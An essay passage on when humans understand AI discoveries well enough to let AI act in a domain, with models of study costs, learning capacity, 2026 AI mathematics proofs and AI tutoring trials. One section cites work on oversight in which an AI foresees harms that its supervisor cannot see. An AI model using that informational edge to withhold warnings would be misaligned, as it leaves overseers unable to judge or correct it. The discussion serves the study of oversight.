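Heck argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because only a being that knew every variable and condition could understand something completely. People therefore have to decide when to stop studying a domain and let the AI act. A simple way to decide is to compare the losses that another year of study would prevent with the losses that another year of waiting would cause.

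Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that people misjudge an outcome, and each year of study halves that chance. Waiting does 20 units of harm a year, for example because patients go without treatment. If a misjudgment would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from misjudgment is 50 units at the start and 25 after a year of study. The table shows how much each further year reduces it.

| Year of study | Chance of misjudgment afterwards | Saved if the loss is 1,000 | Saved if the loss is 10,000 |
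|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 25 | 250 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 12.5 | 125 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 6.3 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 3.1 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 1.6 | 15.6 |

With a loss of 1,000, only the first year of waiting saves more than the 20 units it costs, so people should wait one year. With a loss of 10,000, they should wait four. In general, an nth year of waiting is worthwhile as long as p × L / 2ⁿ is greater than c, where p is the initial chance of misjudgment, L is the loss and c is the yearly cost of waiting.

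Because each year halves the risk, even very large stakes do not justify waiting forever. A possible loss of 10 million units would justify waiting 14 years. If people learned more slowly, so that each year removed only a tenth of the remaining risk, waiting would not be worthwhile for a loss of 1,000, since the first year would save just 5 units. For a loss of 10,000, people should wait nine years instead of four, because the risk would stay high for longer.

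People who think they understand a domain better than they do stop waiting too early. With a possible loss of 1,000, if they believe the chance of misjudgment is 5 percent when it is 20, they will wait one year when they should wait three. The tests could correct this by showing how often people misjudge new cases.

The calculation also works only if there is a right judgment. If informed people cannot agree on whether the teacher benefited, nobody can estimate the probability of getting it wrong. They need concepts that settle the case before they can ask how many years of study the remaining uncertainty justifies.

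### Effects that spill into another domain

An AI can do only what it is permitted to do and still change a domain that people do not understand. Suppose an AI is allowed to design sleep medicines, and it invents a safe pill that lets people feel rested after four hours. Doctors can judge whether the pill works and whether it harms the body. A few years later, employers expect longer days, parents are awake for hours while their children sleep, and people who refuse the pill struggle to find work. Nobody had asked whether people understood how the pill would change work and family life, because the AI had only been making medicine.

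Sometimes the AI can foresee an effect that its supervisor cannot. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a chief executive with no technical training who oversees an AI that plans to rewrite part of a company's login system. The AI discovers that the rewrite would expose a hidden fault in another part of the code, and logins would then sometimes fail when many people used the system at once. The executive cannot inspect the code and would learn of the problem only from failed logins and complaints.

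An honest AI could simply warn the executive, since everyone knows what a failed login is. Warning people about the sleeping pill would be harder. The AI might predict that they will spend their nights differently, but they may not yet have the concepts to tell whether that would make them freer.

A rule against any action with foreseeable effects outside the domains people have opened would forbid nearly all useful work, because almost everything affects something else. But a rule that ignored small effects would be too lax, since they add up. If each of 300 new products reduced the time people spend with friends by 0.1 percent, the total reduction would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰).

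A more workable rule would limit the combined effect of all permitted actions on each domain where the AI isn't yet allowed to act. The AI would report the effects it expects, and people would watch for others. If they found a large change, the work contributing to it would pause while they studied it. But people could set these limits only for effects they already know how to measure, and would need interviews to find the rest.

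### Who has to understand

Heidari and Mohseni let a community share the work of understanding a domain but don't say which community. Specialists are the obvious choice for a bridge, because everyone already agrees that a bridge should stay up and engineers can check whether it will. The public needs only good reasons to trust the engineers, such as a record of sound predictions and rivals who are free to criticize them.

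Specialists could predict how the depression drug will change patients, but they have no special authority on whether the change is a benefit. Their training may even hinder their judgment if it has taught them to equate recovery with a higher mood score. Patients, their families and people who might one day need the drug all have a stake in what "benefit" comes to mean.

Officials would probably have to make the formal decision to open a domain, since voters or courts can hold them responsible for it. But an official who only repeats what specialists say adds no understanding. Officials should at least be able to explain which tests people took, who failed them and what remains uncertain.

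If every citizen had to understand a domain before AI could act in it, nearly all domains would stay closed to AI. A government could instead choose a few hundred citizens at random, pay them to study the drug for several weeks, and have them question specialists, patients and critics. They would take the same kinds of tests as the specialists, with more weight on judging outcomes than on chemistry. The government could also have two such groups work separately, from different teaching materials, and check whether they came to apply the new concepts in the same way.

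The groups might do so and still disagree about whether to allow the drug. Some members may accept a loss of old attachments in exchange for relief, while others find the loss too great, even though they all agree on what happens to patients and what each word means. More study would not necessarily end the disagreement. If unanimous approval were required, any determined minority could keep a domain closed forever, so the requirement can reasonably be only that people understand what they are deciding. The groups would then have to settle the matter by voting, compromising or leaving the choice to each patient.

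## How fast people learn compared with how fast AI discovers

Good tests can show whether people understand a domain, but people still need time to learn it. If AI produces results faster than people can absorb them, the understanding requirement will keep people from using more and more of those results. Researchers have measured several relevant human rates, and since October 2026 mathematics has been a well-documented case of AI outpacing human understanding.

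### Human rates

Reading is the easiest of these to measure. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 199-page paper with 400 words a page would take under six hours. A proof takes much longer because mathematicians keep stopping to work out why one line follows from another. Someone can also read every word of a proof without understanding any of it.

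Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people process about 10 bits of information per second in activities such as typing and solving a Rubik's cube. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the senses take in roughly a billion of them per second. The estimate shows how slowly people turn information into choices, but nobody can convert it into theorems per year. A good definition may take a minute to read and make the next hundred pages easy, and a count of bits doesn't measure that benefit.

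People need years of training before they can contribute to a field. Jones (2009) argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. In related work, Jones found that Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. Understanding someone else's discovery may take less preparation than making one, and an expert can use the same training to understand many results. But a society that suddenly needs more experts will have to wait years for them to train.

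AI may even reduce the number of human experts. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, warns that if AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions may hire fewer students and buy more computing. Eventually too few people would know enough to evaluate and correct the AI systems.

Refereeing comes closest to meeting the understanding requirement, since a referee has to follow an argument and look for flaws in it. Published accounts usually give the time this takes in months or years, not hours. Some long technical papers take years to review, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. A computer confirmed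 it only in November 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. Those thirteen years are a poor guide to the hours of work involved, because a paper can sit unread for months.

### The October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, most of them written by an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on about 9 percent. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved, and says the model settled special cases of another 27 percent.

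The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) also describes an expert's first attempt to read one. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years toward proving the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even slightly better approximate solutions are very hard to compute. The model had now proved it. Moshkovitz could not read the proof without help from an AI. The paper relied on earlier work without explaining how that work got around known impossibility results, its claims were scattered, and its central construction was a recursive code unlike the ones specialists used.

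Other readers had similar trouble. In the Information Age article, a senior mathematician says that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of the papers straight into the bin.

Before the release, OpenAI asked a group of mathematicians for advice. They recommended publishing without waiting for people to check everything or even understand it, according to *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026), a China Science Daily report. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London agreed, because mathematicians would otherwise waste effort on theorems a machine had already proved. The advisers also warned that companies with private models could get ahead of the field and cut mathematicians off from their own subject. They called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

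The understanding requirement would have allowed the release, since it limits only what AI may do with the results.

### How much a computer has checked

Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs in steps so small that a computer can check each one. Leech and colleagues write that 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, around 45 percent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code.

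Both can be right, because some of the code covers only part of a paper. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, 290 theorems have Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise and may have published before the code was finished.

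That leaves about 252 theorems. If each has its own manuscript, they make up 35 percent of the 722 manuscripts, close to the "about a third" that Quanta Magazine gives for results with formal proofs. The counts use different units, so they need not agree exactly. The lowest figure is the best one to use for the number of main theorems a computer has checked.

Computers are also checking proofs faster. In early September 2026, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, in 11 days. By November 9, its researchers could do the same in 30 hours, almost nine times faster. People did not become nine times faster at understanding proofs in those two months. In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, verified findings are taking fewer resources to produce, while understood findings still take about as many as before.

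Mathematicians had gaps in their understanding before AI. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no single person had fully understood it. Mathematicians still relied on the theorem for years. When the startup Axiom Math formalized the proof in November, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. But that gap in understanding grew over decades, and different people knew different parts of the proof. In October, hundreds of results arrived in one day, and nobody knew any part of them.

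### What people have understood since

The best-understood result so far is the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, is that the important zeros of the zeta function all have the same value, 1/2, for one coordinate, the real part. The AI proved that this coordinate is never above 7/8. That is weaker, but most of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it.

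The proof is 199 pages long, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported less than two weeks later that experts had worked through it. They found unexpected connections between old concepts but no new concepts. Two of the people studying it, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered some of the techniques it uses, so they had done part of the learning years before.

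*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first responses. In it, Roman Sauer describes finding a favorite trick from his own work in the solutions to two problems that had seemed completely unrelated. Henry Wilton, who cared about at least thirteen of the problems, expected that checking and digesting the proofs would take months.

These cases suggest that people can understand an AI's proof quickly when they already have the concepts and are eager to know how it works. They don't show how long people would take to understand an average proof. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was the most famous of the 372 problems, and it may be years before anyone studies a less famous result.

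On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full generalized Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The Mathlib Initiative, which oversees Lean's main library of mathematics, and the organization behind Lean confirmed it the next day, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

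Alpöge did not release a paper explaining the proof, joking at first that it would be over 250,000 pages long. The real length is about 60,000 pages. At 400 words a page and ordinary reading speed, a person would need almost 1,700 hours to read it, which is most of a working year. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Buzzard said nobody yet knew *why* the theorem was true.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) says he thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only once they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. Aaronson expects this to take years and wonders how many more such results will appear in the meantime. The next came three days later, on November 23, when Anthropic and then OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). This algebraic relative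 of the P ≠ NP conjecture had been open since the late 1970s.

People are trying to understand the Riemann proof. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on December 1 to hear about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. So far, the proof doesn't seem to need any new kind of mathematics, according to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. If that holds, number theorists may already have most of the concepts they need, as they did for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but they still have to find the main line of argument in an enormous text.

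### Length and exposition

A famous problem does not always need a long proof. If an AI settled one in five pages, a person could read the proof at ordinary speed in less than ten minutes. A specialist would need much longer to check every step, but one person could hold the whole argument in mind, which nobody can do with 60,000 pages. The effort of understanding a result therefore depends heavily on which proof people are given and how well it is written.

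Much of the Riemann proof's length may also be avoidable. Landymore reports that Alpöge let the proof grow for fun and thinks most of it will turn out to be unnecessary. Another mathematician, who had worked on the hypothesis for more than a decade, hurriedly released a proof attempt of under 1,000 pages after Anthropic's announcement. Clearer writing also makes proofs easier to understand. A blogger quoted by theHigherGeometer found most of the October papers hard even for experts, but says Claude produced a better-written version of the unique games paper when asked.

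The mathematician Terence Tao wants his field to give less credit for proving things first and more for digesting proofs. In a passage McBurnett quotes, Tao especially values the stage when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". People would need far fewer hours than the first proofs suggest if they had to understand only the right ones. But somebody has to find the right proof, and until then the result remains in the backlog of AI results that people do not yet understand.

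### The condition for keeping up

People keep up with AI if the hours they need for its new results do not exceed the hours they have:

s × R × h ≤ C

Here s is the share of results that people need to understand, R is the number of results per year, and h is the total expert hours needed to learn each one, counting everyone who has to learn it. C is learning capacity, the expert hours per year that people can spend on new results. If the left side is larger, the backlog grows by s × R − C / h results a year.

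Suppose three experts have to understand each of the 372 results in the October release, and each expert needs 500 hours per result. The work takes 372 × 500 × 3 = 558,000 hours. If 1,000 experts can each spare 300 hours a year, together they can work 300,000 hours a year and finish in about 1.9 years. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how many hours it takes to understand an AI's proof.

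People could therefore keep up with one such release every two years. With one every quarter, they would need 2,232,000 hours a year and would have to learn 7.4 times faster, or else require understanding of only about 13 percent of the results. If they learned no faster, they would understand 200 results a year while 1,488 arrived. After five years the backlog would be 6,440 results, which would take another 32 years to clear even if the AI stopped producing new ones.

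The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption at a time changes.

| Assumption, with quarterly releases | Hours needed per year | Speedup needed | Share people could understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts, 500 hours each | 2,232,000 | 7.4 | 13% |
| One expert per result | 744,000 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Four related results take each expert 800 hours together | 892,800 | 3.0 | 34% |
| 50 hours per expert | 223,200 | None | 100% |
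| Twice as many results | 4,464,000 | 14.9 | 7% |

People may well learn related results faster, because someone who understands one has less to learn for the next. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the October release cite the quasi-Riemann proof. Shorter and clearer proofs could save even more time, and a fall from 500 hours to 50 would remove the backlog in this example.

However, a specialist in geometry can't easily take over a proof in number theory, and the calculation treats experts as interchangeable. People have to meet the condition separately in each field. A field with ten experts could have a large backlog while experts in other fields had hours to spare.

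If the number of results doubles every year and people's capacity to understand them stays the same, the share they can understand halves every year. Learning ten times faster would offset only about 3.3 years of this growth, because results would have increased tenfold by then.

### Results and domains

The understanding requirement is less demanding than these totals suggest, because people need to understand a result only if they can't judge an outcome otherwise. The October results include a slightly faster way to multiply large integers. If an AI used it, people could check whether the product was right without knowing why the method worked. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expected mathematicians who understood the ideas to find some eventually. For now, a backlog of pure mathematics that people don't yet understand would keep AI out of hardly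 any domains.

People also have to learn each domain only once. If that takes 2,000 hours, as in an earlier example, people with 300,000 hours a year for learning could open 150 domains to AI annually. If the domains were harder and took 50,000 hours each, they could open six.

So the requirement could remain workable despite a large backlog of theorems if few of them affected how people judge outcomes. It would be hard to maintain if AI created new *kinds* of outcome faster than people could learn to judge them, for example by releasing dozens of drugs a year that each changed what people want in a different way. The October release gives little information about how fast AI creates new kinds of outcome.

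The condition is more serious for science, because Heidari and Mohseni would count a theorem nobody can explain as a loss even if nobody ever used it. Their priority rule amounts to choosing the 13 percent carefully, but people would have to decide which results were important before they understood them.

### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model of why human effort might keep growing along with the work AI does. Liang divides a task into E decisions. In most, the AI can infer what the person wants. But a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) are *novel*, meaning that the AI's existing knowledge does not cover them, so the person has to say what to do. People also have to check the work, correct mistakes and divide the task into pieces that the AI can handle. If each kind of effort is proportional to the number of decisions, the total human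 effort H is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. A task twice as large then takes twice as much human effort. A better AI can make the number in brackets smaller, but H stops growing with E only if all four terms fall to zero.

In one of Liang's simulations, stating what to do in a novel decision takes a person 1 unit of effort, checking any decision takes 0.05 and correcting a mistake takes 2. If 300 of 1,000 decisions are novel, and the AI gets 95 percent of the routine decisions right but only 30 percent of the novel ones, it makes about 35 + 210 = 245 mistakes. People then spend 300 units stating what to do, 50 checking decisions and 490 correcting mistakes, for a total of 840.

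A more capable AI gets 99 percent of routine decisions and 70 percent of novel ones right, catches 80 percent of its own mistakes, and takes 0.02 units of effort per decision to check. It leaves about 19 mistakes, so people spend 300 units on novel decisions, 20 on checking, and 39 on the remaining mistakes, for a total of 359. Their effort has fallen by more than half, but greater accuracy does not reduce the 300 units spent on novel decisions.

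Liang compares this to Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a computing job runs on many processors. If a share p of the job can be divided among N processors and the rest has to run in order, the job runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

times faster. With ever more processors this approaches 1 / (1 − p). If a tenth of the job has to run in order, even a million processors can't make it more than ten times faster. In Liang's model AI agents correspond to the processors, and the novel decisions to the part that has to run in order.

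The same limit applies to the understanding requirement. Suppose people could understand every result as it appeared until AI made all other work instantaneous. If people still had to understand a share s of the results before using them, and learned no faster than before, the number of results they could use would grow to at most 1 / s times its earlier level. For the 13.4 percent in the example, that is 7.4 times. People can raise the limit by learning faster or by requiring understanding of fewer results, but adding more AI agents would help only if they made people's learning easier.

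### How the model could fail

Liang does not claim to have proved a law and lists five assumptions, each of which could fail:

- *Decisions are independent.* In practice one instruction may settle many later decisions, as when an architect chooses a style for a whole building. People would then need less effort, and it might grow more slowly than the task.
- *A decision is either novel or routine.* Real decisions lie in between, and an AI might guess right 70 percent of the time. Liang thinks this would soften the model's sharp results but leave effort proportional to the size of the task.
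- *People have to inspect the work to check it.* If a computer can check it, as with formal proofs or software tests, the effort of checking may stop growing with the task.
- *People know what they want beforehand.* In exploratory work they find out along the way, so they have to stay involved and the bottleneck gets worse. An AI that pursued goals of its own would need no instructions at all, but that is outside the model.
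- *The AI does not learn during the task.* If it did, novel decisions might become rarer as it went on. If the chance that a decision is novel fell like 1/t, where t is the number of decisions so far, a task of 1,000 decisions would include only about 7 novel ones, and a task of 10,000 about 10. Liang considers this the likeliest way for the model to prove wrong.

The assumption about checking clearly fails for mathematics in late 2026. Liang expected AI to quickly take over tasks with clear standards of correctness, such as mathematical proofs, but also predicted that AI would speed up the use of existing knowledge and not exploration at the frontier. Seven months later a model solved hundreds of open problems in about three hours each, so the second prediction has failed in mathematics.

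Liang could reply that people had already done the novel part by posing the problems. Nicholas Williams makes a related point in the Proofs and Prompts collection: mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since mathematicians had formulated most of these problems over decades. But if solving them no longer counts as novel, the novel share of mathematical work is much smaller than almost anyone thought in March.

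The formula has no term for understanding, because a person can give instructions, check the work and correct it without learning why it is right. The understanding requirement would add that term. A proof checker can make checking nearly effortless, but the new term would remain as long as some of the AI's work creates outcomes that people can't yet judge.

### Why mathematics may mislead

Mathematics needs no laboratory, patients or permits, so an AI can go from a question to a verified answer in an afternoon. Few other fields are like this. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) estimates from published studies that future AI might make mental tasks in biomedicine up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster. In one of the faster physical examples, an automated chemistry system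 ran 688 experiments in 8 days, each of which would have taken about half a day by hand.

The eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted doubted that AI could speed up the design and execution of experiments that much. All eight thought that the time scientists take to adopt new tools would be a critical bottleneck.

Even the highest estimates leave out waiting that nobody can shorten. Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking, two years of laboratory work and six years of following patients in trials. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, those four years shrink to about five weeks, but the drug still takes 6.1 years instead of ten. In slow fields, people can often learn while the experiments run. Here, experts could spend their 500 hours studying the drug during the trials, which might not delay it at all.

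This advantage is smaller if AI starts many trials at once. If a thousand drugs were tested in parallel, each trial would still take six years, but the results would arrive far faster than doctors could absorb them. A shortage of willing patients and clinics would limit the number of trials long before a shortage of ideas did.

In other ways mathematics makes understanding look too easy. Everyone agrees on what the Riemann hypothesis says, so mathematicians only have to learn why it is true. With the invented treatment for depression, experts could learn all the chemistry and still have to work out with everyone else what "benefit" should mean. Nobody knows how to estimate how many hours that would take, and it would still be necessary even if the treatment were explained in an elegant five-page paper.

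The requirement may be hardest to meet in domains where AI can discover things as fast as in mathematics, but the questions are as unclear as the one about benefit. An AI can invent a trading strategy, a form of advertising or a kind of contract between machines and try it on people within a day. A proof checker can't confirm that the result is good, and without a six-year trial, millions of people may be living with the consequences before they have had time to think about it.

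## Whether assistance or enhancement can speed up human understanding

People could reduce the backlog by learning faster. To keep up with quarterly releases in the earlier example, they would have to learn 7.4 times faster, so an expert who now needs 500 hours to understand a result would have to do so in about 68. AI might help, since it can teach as well as discover. In the trial that has so far measured learning speed most directly, students with AI learned about a quarter more in the same time.

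### Learning what a machine discovered

Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn ideas that only a machine has found. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself until it was better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained something missing from human games and another AI could learn to use it from examples. They then made puzzles from chess positions that illustrated each idea.

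Four of the world's best chess grandmasters each tried 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same ideas. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 52 new puzzles afterward.

One grandmaster failed all four early puzzles on an idea that combined hindering the opponent with attacking on both sides of the board, but later solved two of four. Another struggled with the idea that space matters more than lost pieces, and missed a later puzzle after solving an earlier one.

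The study had no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier puzzles. A move counted as correct only if AlphaZero had chosen it. Grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes and then played something else, so the scores may understate what they learned. Still, the result is encouraging, because the players picked up unfamiliar ideas from a few examples, without explanation in words.

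Go players also had a chance to learn from AI after March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. The study used another program, KataGo, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of play had barely changed for 66 years, but it improved markedly once superhuman programs appeared. On the study's index, it rose by about 0.6 points for ordinary moves and 1.1 points for the first move in each game that departed from all earlier games.

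Shin and colleagues found evidence that the players' improvement came from more than memorizing the programs' moves. About 60 percent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21 almost every game had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also responded better after an opponent made a move the program would not have made.

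The study compares play before and after an event, so other changes in professional Go may have contributed. It also measures how well people chose, not whether they could explain their choices. The earlier rate of improvement was close to zero, so dividing the later rate by it would give a misleadingly large speedup.

### How much faster people learn with an AI tutor

Researchers have to keep study time equal or record it to measure learning speed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, then tested everyone without it.

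Without AI, the session raised students' test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. Access to AI added another 0.28. If learning is proportional to time, students with access learned about 1.27 times as fast (1.30 / 1.02). At that speed, the expert would need about 390 hours instead of 500.

Only about 70 percent of the students with access used the AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that using it added 0.41 standard deviations, which would make learning 1.4 times as fast. But more students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test, which may explain about a fifth of the gain from access. A week later, the gain from access was 0.21 standard deviations, though that estimate is less certain.

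*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect among 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student took one lesson from an AI tutor at home and another in a class with group activities. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor and about 60 minutes learning in class. Dividing the gains by these times suggests that they learned almost 2.9 times as fast with the tutor.

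That figure is fragile, because students who spent longer on the lesson did not score higher. The abstract of the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reports that students learned "significantly more in less time" and no longer includes "more than twice as much". The researchers had also given the tutor step-by-step solutions to keep its explanations accurate, which nobody could do for a discovery that no person understands.

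AI has less of an advantage over a personal tutor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human tutors among 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. After an hour of AI tutoring, participants improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who had watched unrelated videos. Participants with human tutors improved about as much. The cheapest AI tutor cost 7 cents a session, while the researchers assumed a human tutor would cost $75 an hour.

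At that price, AI could teach far more people at once, even if each learned no faster than with a human tutor. This would eventually increase learning capacity by producing more experts.

Northcutt and colleagues also raise the possibility of "recursive human self-improvement", in which better teaching makes people more capable, and they then develop and use even better teaching. The study tests only the first step, whether AI improves people's abilities. Nobody has shown that gains from successive rounds multiply, but if they did, and each round made people 1.27 times as fast, it would take nine rounds to exceed a 7.4-fold speedup.

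Other recent trials found modest benefits:

- British students preparing for school science exams scored 0.33 standard deviations higher with an AI tutor in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). But 31 percent of participants dropped out before the final test, more of them from the group without the tutor.
- In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI chose the order of each student's practice problems. This raised scores on an exam without AI by 0.15 standard deviations, with no extra teaching time.
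- Trainees practicing simulated surgery did about as well with AI tutors as with expert instructors, according to *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, which combined several studies. They also found the AI lessons more distracting.

There is still little good evidence on whether AI helps students learn. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, draws on a collection of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 gave strong causal evidence. Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. The review found no evidence yet on whether AI produces long-term gains.

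People have to keep judging a domain for as long as AI acts in it, so what they learn about it has to last. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a lesson with AI. They concluded that an early advantage lasts only with suitable practice afterwards.

Most of these trials also taught settled material to beginners. An expert studying a new proof may gain less from a tutor because they don't need basic explanations, or more because they can ask better questions. Much of the evidence comes from AI models that were already old by late 2026, and newer ones may teach better. But even if the Harvard figure applied to the example of quarterly releases, people would understand only about 38 percent of the results.

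### When AI does the learner's work

AI can also leave people knowing less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 17 percent lower on the quiz, and they had not completed the tasks significantly faster. Some had spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

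Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant:

| What developers did | Developers | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
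| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The two developers who questioned the AI about its code scored more than twice as high as those who only pasted it in, and spent less than five minutes longer. This suggests that asking questions may have helped, but the groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the best scorers may simply have been more curious or skilled.

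Larger studies found similar differences. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students. An AI tutor raised their scores on math practice by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 percent and did not detectably lower exam scores.

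Outside such trials, students may use AI to finish their work faster rather than to learn from it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students finished unsupervised online word problems faster but did worse on such problems in supervised tests.

A likely explanation is that people learn by recalling what they know, trying something, and noticing and correcting their mistakes. They still do this work when given a good explanation or hint, but not when given a finished answer. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers without AI ran into more errors, and they outscored the others by the most on quiz questions about finding errors. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who worked harder on logic puzzles by themselves improved more, while how often they asked AI for help made no apparent difference.

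Fan cautions that this explanation is not yet established. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different AI tools, but they have not randomly assigned how much of the thinking people do themselves. More struggle isn't always better, either. In another trial that Fan describes, students who were only prompted to reflect were less likely to revise their work than students who were told what to change.

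The understanding requirement could encourage the wrong kind of help. A company waiting for experts to understand a profitable new treatment would want them to finish quickly, and they could do so by letting AI write their explanations and predictions. Testing the experts without AI, and repeating the tests some weeks later, would make this less tempting. Planners should also distrust optimistic forecasts of faster learning. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had worked without AI guessed that using AI would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured effect was 3.9 points.

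### Summaries, debates and mediated discussions

AI can also help people deliberate by summarizing what they have to read, arguing different sides of a question, or helping a group find common ground.

Summaries save the most reading. A person could read a 20-page summary of the 60,000-page Riemann proof in little more than half an hour, but would probably have to take most of the argument on trust. Summaries can also omit important limits on a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten AI models. The models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to make a finding sound more general than it was. Newer models may be more careful, but if the trial of the depression drug included only adults who had agreed to have their wants changed, a summary that left this out could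 make people think they understood the drug's effects on everyone.

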